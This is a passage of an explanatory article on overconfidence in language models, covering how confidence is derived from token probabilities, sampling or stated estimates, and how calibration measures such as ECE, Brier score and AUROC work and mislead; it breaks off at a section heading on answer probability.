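# Overconfidence in language models: measurement, causes and feedback-stability accounts

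## What is overconfidence in a language model?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It is overconfident when the confidence attached to its answers is higher than the rate at which those answers are right. For example, in *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for the capital of the Canadian province of Saskatchewan. The capital is Regina, but the model answered Saskatoon, the province's largest city, with a probability of 0.987. If that probability were accurate, about 13 in 1,000 such answers would be wrong.

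Confidence here means a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that the model's answer is correct. A model can have confidence in this sense without feeling sure of anything. The most direct way to get the number starts from the calculations the model uses to generate text.

### From logits to an answer

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

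p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a number that divides the logits and equals 1 by default. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with logits 5, 2 and 1. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so a lead of three points makes the first token about twenty times as probable as the second. At T = 2 the probabilities are closer together, at 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. An answer several tokens long therefore has several probabilities, and the 0.987 for Saskatoon is their geometric mean.

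A language model assigns probabilities to text. Softmax guarantees that these probabilities are positive and add up to 1, but it does not depend on whether the text is true. Researchers have to check whether continuations with probability 0.9 are true answers nine times in ten. Free-form answers make this harder because, as *When Confidence Fails* (2026) points out, many different outputs can be valid responses to the same question. If the question is about the capital of Saskatchewan, "Regina" and "The capital is Regina" are the same answer, but the model divides probability between them.

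The logits result from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict each token in a large and varied body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token, which is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9 and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The result is a base model, which continues text and may well follow a question with more questions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as a foundation that developers adapt to particular uses.

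Post-training is that adaptation, and it turns a base model into an assistant ("Instruct" in a model's name usually marks it). It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Developers may follow this with preference training. One common method, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the response marked as better relative to the other. Developers may also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems, and reinforce the attempts that pass. Preference training and graded tasks reward responses that a rater or a checker scores highly, rather than a match with whatever text came next, as in pretraining. Huang and colleagues attribute confident errors like the one about Saskatoon largely to post-training.

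Token probabilities are only one source of confidence. Researchers work with three:

- Answer probability is confidence computed from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, as in the Saskatoon case.
- Sampling agreement is the share of repeated samples, drawn at random for the same question, that give the same answer.
- Stated confidence, which papers usually call verbalized confidence, is a number or phrase that the model writes when a prompt asks how likely its answer is to be right.

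Kim and Kang (2026), in *Asking Is Not Enough*, identify token probabilities and stated confidence as especially common measures of a model's confidence. These measures can differ for the same answer, so a claim about a model's confidence is incomplete unless it specifies the measure used.

### Calibration belongs to a set of answers

The ideal against which researchers measure all three is calibration. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, give the standard definition. Let Y be 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let f(X) be the confidence that goes with the answer to question X. Confidence is calibrated if, for every value p that it takes,

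P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

A model is perfectly calibrated if 80% of its answers with confidence 0.8 are right, 60% of those with confidence 0.6 are right, and so on for every confidence level that occurs.

A single answer can't show whether a model is overconfident. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, who composed the song "Glad to Be Unhappy". The model answered Randy Newman with a stated confidence of 0.9, but the composer was Richard Rodgers. Many people would call this error a hallucination, but it is not by itself evidence of overconfidence, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in ten of its 0.9 answers wrong.

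Many more answers are needed to tell overconfidence from bad luck. If a model gives 20 answers at 0.9 and 16 are right, the shortfall could be chance, since a calibrated model would do that badly or worse about 13% of the time. If it gives 100 such answers and only 60 are right, luck is not a plausible explanation. There are enough answers to test whether the Saskatoon error reflects overconfidence, because Huang and colleagues asked the same model about 22,000 factual questions. It gave 6,908 answers with a probability of 0.95 or above, and 1,768 of them, or about 26%, were wrong. A calibrated model would be expected to get at most 5% of them wrong.

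Overconfidence on a whole test is mean confidence minus accuracy. By this measure, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) finds a gap of 9 points across eleven models, with 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. Overconfidence can also be measured within a band of confidence, and the two results can differ. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half with 50% confidence and gets 60% right. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so it shows no overconfidence on the whole test, but it is overconfident by ten points on the answers people are most likely to trust. Summary scores such as the expected calibration error (the average gap across bins of answers) and the Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome) exist partly because the whole-test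 measure can hide such errors.

A model can be overconfident without stating high confidence. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study in which models had to name the person who wrote a text, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated a mean confidence of 43% but named the right person 5% of the time. The Claude models in the same test were underconfident. All of these figures depend on the questions in the test, so calling a model overconfident means that it is overconfident on questions like those.

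### Accuracy and discrimination are separate matters

Accuracy, calibration and discrimination are different properties of a model. Accuracy is how often its answers are right. Calibration is whether its confidence matches that rate. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low that confidence is overall. A model can be very accurate but badly calibrated, or calibrated but of little use. Four invented models, each answering 100 questions, show how these properties can vary separately.

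| Model | Right answers | Confidence | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.99 on every answer | No, 9 points too high | No |
| B | 50 | 0.50 on every answer | Yes | No |
| C | 50 | 0.95 on the right answers, 0.85 on the wrong ones | No, 40 points too high on average | Perfectly |
| D | 50 | 0.90 on 50 answers (45 right), 0.10 on the other 50 (5 right) | Yes | Well, with some mistakes |

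Model A is by far the most accurate, but its confidence doesn't help a user find its ten errors. Lowering every 0.99 to 0.90 would make A calibrated but leave the errors just as hard to find. Mbacke and colleagues use the case of Model B to show that calibration alone can be uninformative, since anyone who knows the average accuracy can attach it to every answer. Model C scores very badly on the measure of overconfidence, but a user who has seen its record could accept every answer above 0.9, reject the rest and make no mistakes. Model D combines the properties people usually want from a confidence score, even though half its answers are wrong.

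*Calibration Is Not Enough* reports that research on language models judges confidence almost exclusively by calibration or discrimination. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested discrimination by having six frontier models judge an author's age and checking whether, within each model, higher stated confidence went with right answers. In five of the six it did not, or it went with wrong answers. The models' average stated confidence differed widely and reliably, so on this task stated confidence was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. This case study covers one unusual task and does not show that stated confidence is uninformative everywhere.

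### Three kinds of overconfidence in people

The term "overconfidence" comes from psychology, where it covers several things that researchers long treated as one. Moore and Healy distinguished them in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), mostly using examples from a ten-question quiz.

Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did. A student who believes she got five questions right, when she got three, has overestimated her score. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when the student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure of one's beliefs. Psychologists often test for it by asking people to estimate a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, by giving a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, but people's ranges contain it less than half the time.

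The three kinds of overconfidence do not rise and fall together. Moore and Healy report that people overestimate their own scores on hard tasks yet believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores yet believe they did better. They explain this without appealing to vanity. After a quiz, a person has only a rough sense of how it went, so a sensible estimate lies between the score she expected beforehand and the score she now feels she got. Suppose she expected 5 and gives that expectation a weight of 0.4. If she scored 2 and her feeling is accurate, she estimates 3.2, which is too high. If she scored 9 and her feeling is accurate, she estimates 7.4, which is too low. She has even less information about other people, so her estimates of their scores stay closer to 5. She therefore places herself below others on the hard quiz and above them on the easy one.

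In most tests of overconfidence, a language model answers a question and estimates how likely its answer is to be right. Psychologists have long used the same design with people, but Moore and Healy argue that it cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. In one of their examples, a person is asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. If she is too sure that her answer of "liqueur" is correct, she is overestimating her performance on that item and also holding a belief about absinthe too firmly, which is overprecision. No further fact could distinguish the two. To separate them, researchers have to ask how many items in a set she got right and how sure she is of that total. A student who is convinced she failed an exam she passed, for example, underestimates her performance but is overprecise about that estimate. Michael and colleagues, including Moore, say that their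 own single-item tests of language models have the same limitation.

Overplacement rarely comes up in this work because measuring it requires someone to compare the model with. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) is an exception. It had models answer as a randomly chosen person, an expert or a layman, giving a confidence each time, and compared overconfidence in those roles with overconfidence in the models' own answers. The method is ingenious, but a model's imitation of a layman only indirectly measures how the model would rank itself against one. The usual finding that a language model is overconfident means only that its item-by-item confidence exceeded its accuracy on a given set of questions.

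### What the gap costs someone who relies on an answer

Whether a person should use an answer as it stands, check it or set it aside depends on the chance that it is wrong. Suppose that using a correct answer unchecked saves one hour and using a wrong one wastes nine. Relying on the answer is worthwhile only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. At a confidence of 0.95, the expected saving is half an hour. But if answers at that level are right only 75% of the time, the user loses an average of an hour and a half per answer by following a rule that would have been sound if the confidence had been accurate. Mbacke and colleagues make the general point that calibrated probabilities can be used directly in calculations of expected benefit, unlike a score that only tends to be higher for right answers.

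Automatic filters have the same problem. A common safeguard sends every answer with confidence below some threshold to a person and lets the rest through. This catches low-confidence errors but misses near-certain ones, which is why Huang and colleagues count errors at 0.95 and above separately. Any threshold up to 0.98 would have let the Saskatoon error through. Underconfidence is also a problem, though usually a milder one, because it leads people to check answers that were fine.

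The user also can't correct for the gap without knowing the model's record. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a small chart-reading quiz built from 34 underlying questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated a mean confidence of about 98%, but the OpenAI model was right on 97% of the items and the Google model on 84%. A user looking at a single answer from either model would see much the same confidence. Sánchez, whose main subject is financial due diligence, stresses that the loss falls on the portfolio manager who signs off on the purchase, not on the model.

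Some evidence suggests that overconfidence passes from models to the people who use them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* that people who had input from a model answered more accurately than people without it, but that their overconfidence more than doubled.

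## How is calibration measured, and when do the measures mislead?

A user can correct for a model's overconfidence if they have a record of how confident it was in each answer and which answers were right. Researchers summarize such records with a few standard scores, which often rank different models first. Each score can be calculated by hand for an invented record of 20 answers, in which the model used three levels of confidence and got 14 answers right.

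| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | +0.25 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | +0.08 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| All (mean 0.81) | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | +0.11 |

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy on the vertical axis against confidence on the horizontal axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, the point for 0.95 is far below the diagonal, the point for 0.75 is just below it, and the point for 0.55 is well above it. All three are at nearly the same height, so the model was right about equally often at all three confidence levels.

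Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used these diagrams to compare a five-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one. The small network's points stayed close to the diagonal. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The researchers also warn that the diagrams don't show how many answers each point represents. In the example, the point at 0.95 represents ten answers and the point at 0.55 only four.

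Expected calibration error (ECE) takes these numbers into account. Real confidences usually have many different values, so researchers first sort the answers into bins, often ten equal intervals between 0 and 1. If bin b holds n_b of the N answers, then

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that are right and conf(b) is their mean confidence. With ten bins, each of the three confidence levels has a bin to itself, so

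ECE = 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.083 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.19.

Maximum calibration error is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, here 0.25. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters most. But a bin with very few answers can determine the result. If the model had given one more answer, with 0.65 confidence in an otherwise empty bin, and got it wrong, the maximum would have risen to 0.65.

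Neither measure shows the direction of the error. An ECE of 0.19 could come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture of both. The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, does show the direction. Here it is +0.11, so the model is overconfident overall. The gap is smaller than the ECE because underconfidence at 0.55 cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere.

The same cancellation can happen inside a bin. Putting the same 20 answers into one bin lowers the ECE from 0.19 to 0.11, which is the size of the signed gap. Splitting them into two bins, with the ten least confident answers in one and the ten most confident in the other, gives an ECE of 0.14.

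Overconfidence and underconfidence often cancel out in real data. Michael and colleagues found that models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so averaging the signed gap over both would understate the errors on each. The choice of bins can also mislead. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, cite two earlier studies in which changing the number of bins could reverse which of two models appeared better calibrated.

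### Squared error and honest reporting

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. It does not need bins, and a lower score is better. A right answer at 0.95 adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The 20 squared differences add up to 5.01, more than half of it from the three wrong answers at 0.95, so the Brier score is 5.01 / 20 = 0.2505.

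The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. Suppose an answer has probability q of being right and the model reports p. The squared error is (1 − p)² if the answer is right and p² if it is wrong, so the expected error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q, so reporting any other value raises the expected error.

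Some reasonable-looking penalties reward overconfidence. If the penalty is the distance between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), a model that reports confidence p in an answer with probability q of being right has an expected penalty of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. With q = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a report of 1. The model would minimize its expected penalty by claiming certainty about every answer that was more likely right than wrong.

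The log score is another proper rule. It is −log p when the answer is right and −log(1 − p) when it is wrong, and its expected value is also lowest at p = q. Pretraining applies the same kind of penalty to tokens. The average log score for the 20 answers is 0.793, using natural logarithms.

The two proper rules differ mainly in how they penalize wrong answers given with near-certainty. A wrong answer at 0.95 confidence gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of 3.0. At 0.999, the Brier score rises only to 1.00, but the log score rises to 6.9. A single wrong answer at a stated confidence of 100% makes the average log score infinite, so evaluators have to cap confidences before using it. The Brier score is therefore easier to use with stated confidence, but the log score is better for distinguishing a model that is wrong once in a hundred near-certain answers from one that is wrong once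 in a thousand.

The Brier score combines several properties, which a decomposition published by the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973 separates. Let a be accuracy over the whole record. Then

- uncertainty = a(1 − a)
- calibration loss = Σ_b (n_b / N)(conf(b) − acc(b))²
- resolution = Σ_b (n_b / N)(acc(b) − a)²

and the Brier score is uncertainty plus calibration loss minus resolution. The identity is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, as they do here:

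0.2505 = 0.2100 + 0.0413 − 0.0008.

Uncertainty is the score obtained by assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy. Calibration loss is a squared version of ECE. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels, and it lowers the score because that variation helps separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The example has almost no resolution because accuracy is close to 0.70 at every confidence level.

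The uncertainty term makes it hard to compare models by Brier score alone. In *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions three times each and stated a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, at 0.103. However, Gemini was more accurate, answering correctly 82.7% of the time compared with Claude's 76.0%, so their uncertainty terms are about 0.143 and 0.182. Claude's stated confidence was more informative, because it improved on always stating its overall accuracy by about 0.079, roughly twice Gemini's 0.040.

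The benchmark's baseline of 0.1875 has a similar problem. It is the expected score of someone who picks one of four options at random and always reports 25%. Five of the 15 models did worse than this. But a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% would also do worse, scoring 0.24, even though it is just as well calibrated as the random guesser and far more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was right 60.6% of the time, scored 0.227. That is worse than the baseline but slightly better than the 0.239 it would have got by always reporting 60.6%.

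A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives a model the best expected score for reporting its true confidence in an answer, but a good answer doesn't necessarily score better than a bad one. A model that answered every question wrongly with a confidence of 0 would get a perfect Brier score. Partly to rule this out, *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate reward for accuracy when training models on calibration.

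### Discrimination and the model that always says 0.70

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is the expected value when confidence is unrelated to correctness. The example has 14 right and 6 wrong answers, which make 84 pairs. Confidence is higher for the right answer in 25 pairs, tied in 32, and higher for the wrong answer in 27. AUROC is therefore (25 + 16) / 84 = 0.488, or about chance.

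AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that raising every confidence by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged, and they consider it less useful than calibration for deployment. That is fair when people act on the confidence value itself, but someone who can set a cutoff from past results needs only the order.

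Suppose another model gets 14 of the same 20 questions right and reports 0.70 confidence every time. Its ECE is 0, its Brier score is 0.21, and its AUROC is 0.5. It does better than the original model on all three measures, though its confidence is as uninformative as Model B's. Replacing the original model's varied confidences with a single number would therefore have been an improvement.

Finlay and colleagues report ECE, Brier score and AUROC together because giving every answer the same confidence can produce an ECE of 0. The four invented models from the previous section, each with 100 answers, show how much the measures can differ.

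| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90 right, always 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.5 |
| B: 50 right, always 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C: 50 right, 0.95 if right and 0.85 if wrong | 0.45 | 0.363 | 1 |
| D: 50 right, 0.90 or 0.10 with some mistakes | 0 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

B and D tie for the best ECE but have different Brier scores. C has the worst Brier score and ranks first only on AUROC. A and D have nearly the same Brier score, A because it is accurate and D because its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones well.

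Real models can also rank differently on Brier score and ECE. On Confidence Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than the older Claude Opus 4.1 (0.149 against 0.191) but a worse ECE (0.141 against 0.124). The older model may be better calibrated, but its lower ECE doesn't show that its confidence was more useful.

### Why ECE is hard to estimate

Expected calibration error (ECE) is biased upward in small samples. Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, its accuracy in a bin will usually be a little above or below its confidence by chance. ECE averages the absolute differences, so these chance deviations don't cancel out.

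The bias can be large. A perfectly calibrated model that gave the same 20 confidences as in the example would have an average ECE of about 0.115 from luck alone, and its ECE would be 0.19 or higher about 9% of the time. The example's ECE of 0.19 is therefore only weak evidence of miscalibration. The ten answers at 0.95 are stronger evidence, since a calibrated model would get seven or fewer of them right only about 1% of the time. With 2,000 answers in the same proportions, a calibrated model's average ECE would fall to about 0.011.

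Confidence Bench has 200 questions per run. With that many questions, a perfectly calibrated model whose answers were spread evenly over ten confidence bins would still have an average ECE of about 0.07 by chance. Real answers cluster at a few confidence levels, which lowers this figure, but the best models' reported ECEs, from 0.067 to 0.086, are close enough to it that their order is weak evidence of which model is better calibrated. The reported standard deviations only measure how much results varied when the same questions were asked again. A different set of 200 questions could shift the results further.

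Binning can also make the measured calibration error too low. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, the binned error is never larger than the true error. A model that is overconfident on half the answers in a bin and underconfident on the other half can look perfectly calibrated. They recalibrated an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy using a standard method, then measured its calibration on 25,000 held-out images. With 15 bins, the measured error (here the root mean square gap) was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

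Using more bins reduces the cancellation but leaves fewer answers in each bin, which worsens the upward bias. On small benchmarks, no number of bins avoids both problems.

ECE can also jump when confidence barely changes. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, a model answers two questions with a confidence of 0.5 on each and gets one right, so its ECE is 0. If its confidence rises to 0.501 on the right answer and falls to 0.499 on the wrong one, each answer has its own confidence level. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then 0.499 at both levels, so the ECE is 0.499. Yet the change improved the model's confidence scores, since the right answer now ranks above the wrong one.

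Binning does not reliably prevent such jumps. In the two-question example, an odd number of equal-width bins puts both answers in the middle bin and gives an ECE of 0, while an even number puts a boundary at 0.5, which separates the answers and gives an ECE near one half. The problem is worst for answer probabilities, which can take almost any value. Stated confidence takes fewer values. In Confidence Bench, for example, it is a whole number from 0 to 100, so many answers share the same confidence and their accuracy is easier to estimate.

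Even a precise ECE can mislead if the test is easy. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.99 will have an ECE of 0.01 on a test where it is right 98% of the time, and 0.39 on one where it is right 60% of the time. The first ECE is low only because the model's fixed confidence happens to be close to its accuracy on an easy test. Similarly, the two models in the chart-reading quiz described earlier differed in accuracy but hardly at all in confidence.

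On a hard test, a method can lower ECE just by lowering confidence across the board. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, replaced stated confidence with a score built from token probabilities and the consistency of the model's explanations. For GPT-4o-mini, ECE fell from 39 points to 21 on a set of claims that take several steps to check. ECE alone can't show whether the new score is better at identifying wrong verdicts or is mostly just lower. The paper also reports AUROC, which measures how well a score separates correct verdicts from wrong ones.

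### Repairs and what they leave unsolved

One remedy is to use bins that hold equal numbers of answers. Language models often give most of their answers at high confidence, so nearly all of them may fall in the top one or two of ten equal-width bins. Equal-count bins show more detail where the answers are concentrated and avoid nearly empty bins. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used ten equal-count bins to measure several open models and found high ECE together with strong discrimination, the same pattern as Model C. But researchers still have to choose the number of bins, and when many answers share a stated confidence of 95%, the bin boundaries may separate them arbitrarily.

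The ECE sweep chooses the number of bins from the data. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its calibration measurements. The method keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, on the assumption that a drop in accuracy means the bins have become too small. In the example, it would reject three bins because accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.67 between the two lowest confidence levels. The assumption is reasonable if more confident answers are more often right. Where they aren't, as with most of the models in the age-guessing test described earlier, the method will merge bins and hide some of the calibration error.

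Debiased estimators correct for luck by subtracting an estimate of its contribution. For squared calibration error, Kumar and colleagues use a formula from meteorology that replaces each bin's squared gap with

(conf(b) − acc(b))² − acc(b)(1 − acc(b)) / (n_b − 1).

The second term is the squared gap expected from chance alone in a bin of that size. In the top bin of the example, subtracting it reduces the squared gap from 0.0625 to 0.0392. In the two smaller bins, it is larger than the squared gap, so their corrected values are negative. The total calibration loss falls from 0.0413 to 0.0038, so more than nine-tenths of it could be noise.

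Kumar and colleagues also prove that the number of answers needed for an accurate estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins, instead of in proportion to it. The correction removes most of the average bias but doesn't recover errors that cancel inside a bin, and a single corrected estimate from 20 answers is still very uncertain. The proof covers squared error. For ECE, they offer only a heuristic correction that worked well in their experiments.

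Smooth ECE avoids the jumps that ordinary ECE has at bin boundaries. It estimates accuracy at each confidence level from answers with similar confidence, giving the closest ones the most weight. The result still depends on how wide a range of confidence counts as similar. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports smooth ECE alongside ordinary ECE, Brier score and AUROC. On Confidence Bench, the two leading models are further apart on smooth ECE than on ordinary ECE. Claude Opus 4.6 has an ECE of 0.069 and a smooth ECE of 0.059, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has 0.086 and 0.115.

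Smooth calibration error is a restricted version of ECE. ECE can be calculated by multiplying each confidence level's signed gap by its share of answers and by a weight between −1 and 1, then choosing the weights that make the total as large as possible. Those weights are 1 wherever the model is overconfident and −1 wherever it is underconfident. Smooth calibration error, as given in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025), is the largest total possible when the weights of any two confidence levels differ by no more than the levels themselves do. For example, two levels that are 0.2 apart can have weights that differ by at most 0.2.

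In the example, the best permitted weights are 1 at 0.95, 0.8 at 0.75 and 0.6 at 0.55, which give

0.125 + 0.020 − 0.024 = 0.121.

The restriction prevents the jump in the two-question example, because 0.499 and 0.501 must now get almost the same weight. But it also allows some errors to cancel again. Here the underconfidence at 0.55 reduces the total, even though it is a real error that could matter to someone deciding whether to check those answers.

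Błasiok and colleagues propose that all these repairs should estimate the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change in confidence that would make the model perfectly calibrated. In the two-question example, that distance is only 0.001, since moving both confidences back to 0.5 is enough. In the example with 20 answers, moving each confidence level to its own accuracy would take an average change of 0.19, the same as the ECE. ECE is therefore an upper limit on the distance. The distance is smaller here, because moving every answer to 0.70 would also calibrate the model, with an average change of only 0.17. It can't be less than 0.11, because mean confidence has to fall from 0.81 to 0.70.

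The distance is clearly defined but hard to compute, because it depends on which questions the model could be asked, and a calibration record normally contains only confidences and outcomes. Błasiok and colleagues prove that no measure based on those alone can do better than a rough, quadratic approximation. For one of the measures they recommend, a true distance of 0.01 could appear as anything up to 0.1.

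They also improve ordinary binned ECE by shifting all the bin boundaries by the same random amount and adding the average bin width to the result. The sum is an upper limit on the distance from calibration. With ten bins, though, the added width is 0.1, which is larger than the ECE of most of the better models on Confidence Bench. Using 100 bins would reduce it to 0.01 but would require far more answers.

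Gopalan and Hu (2025) conclude in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that no existing measure meets all four of their requirements. A measure should keep the practical benefits of calibration, be efficient to estimate, change little when confidence changes little, and extend beyond yes-or-no outcomes. They judge that ECE meets only the first requirement and smooth calibration error meets the first three. The last requirement is not pressing for most language model tests, because a grader has already marked each answer right or wrong. The case for smooth measures is therefore good when confidence varies continuously, but weaker when a model uses only a few round numbers.

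### Selective accuracy and the risk-coverage curve

Researchers can also test how well confidence works as a filter by having the system abstain whenever its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Risk is one minus selective accuracy. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and if confidence is informative, it should also lower risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk at each level of coverage.

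In the example, answering everything gives 100% coverage and 70% selective accuracy. Requiring a confidence of at least 0.75 reduces coverage to 80%, and 11 of the 16 remaining answers (69%) are right. Requiring 0.95 reduces coverage to 50%, but accuracy is again 70%, so abstaining on half the questions doesn't make the system more reliable. With Model D, answering only at 0.90 also reduces coverage to 50%, but accuracy rises from 50% to 90%.

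Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the confidences. Despite its very poor ECE, Model C reaches a selective accuracy of 100% at half coverage, but only if the user sets the cutoff from the model's past results. A user who assumed that 0.85 was high enough would accept every wrong answer. Calibration matters when people choose a threshold by reading the confidence as a probability, while discrimination limits how much any threshold can achieve.

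Some researchers summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. This area depends on overall accuracy as well as discrimination. Model A's risk is 10% at every level of coverage, so its area is 0.10. Model D's risk is 10% up to half coverage and then climbs to 50%, which gives an area of about 0.22. A therefore scores better, even though its confidence is no guide to which of its answers are wrong. A few points on the curve, such as the accuracy at 50%, 80% and 100% coverage, are easier to interpret and show the difference between the models.

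### What a calibration report should contain

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All of them gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included it three years earlier. The review was illustrative and may have missed isolated cases. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score, and reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method.

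Most of the problems above would remain if researchers just added a single score, especially ECE. A useful report starts with how the researchers obtained the model's confidence, including the exact prompt if the model stated it, and how they graded the answers. It gives the number of questions, the accuracy and the mean confidence, so that readers can see whether the model was overconfident or underconfident overall. A reliability diagram should show how many answers each point represents. If the report includes ECE, it should also give the type and number of bins and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on a test of that size.

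A report should give the Brier score alongside the score the model would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. It should also include AUROC and selective accuracy at a few levels of coverage, which show whether the confidence helps to find errors. Each figure needs an uncertainty interval that reflects the choice of questions. Kumar and colleagues, for example, computed theirs by resampling the test data with replacement 1,000 times and repeating the measurement on each sample.

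Benchmarks should state how they score refusals, because leaving refusals out can favor a model that refuses the hardest questions. Confidence Bench counts a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. This sensibly keeps refusals in the score, but such a guess is calibrated by construction, so a model that often refuses would tend to have a lower ECE than its actual answers alone would give. GPT-5 Nano refused or gave an unusable answer 18.7% of the time, often enough for the rule to matter. Reporting the refusal rate separately lets readers judge the effect.

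Results should also be broken down by subject and difficulty. Gopalan and Hu describe a predictor of disease risk that is calibrated over the whole population but wrong for patients with a particular medical history. If there are few such patients, the errors barely affect the overall score. A language model could also be calibrated across a broad benchmark but badly overconfident about drug doses, for example, and a user with a medical question could not tell this from the overall score.

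Most of these scores are easy to compute for multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and coding tests, where graders already mark each answer right or wrong and researchers only need to collect the model's confidence. Long free-form answers are harder, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge. One response may contain several claims, some true and some false, so researchers must first decide what counts as correct and what the confidence refers to.

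## Where is a model's confidence read from?

Measures of confidence can differ greatly for the same answer. In an invented example, a model is asked for the capital of Saskatchewan and has five possible outputs, in which every word is one token.

| Output | Probability | Geometric mean per token |
|---|---|---|
| Regina | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The capital is Regina | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| It's Regina | 0.10 | 0.32 |
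| Saskatoon | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The capital is Saskatoon | 0.05 | 0.47 |

The three outputs that name Regina have a total probability of 0.70.

### Answer probability

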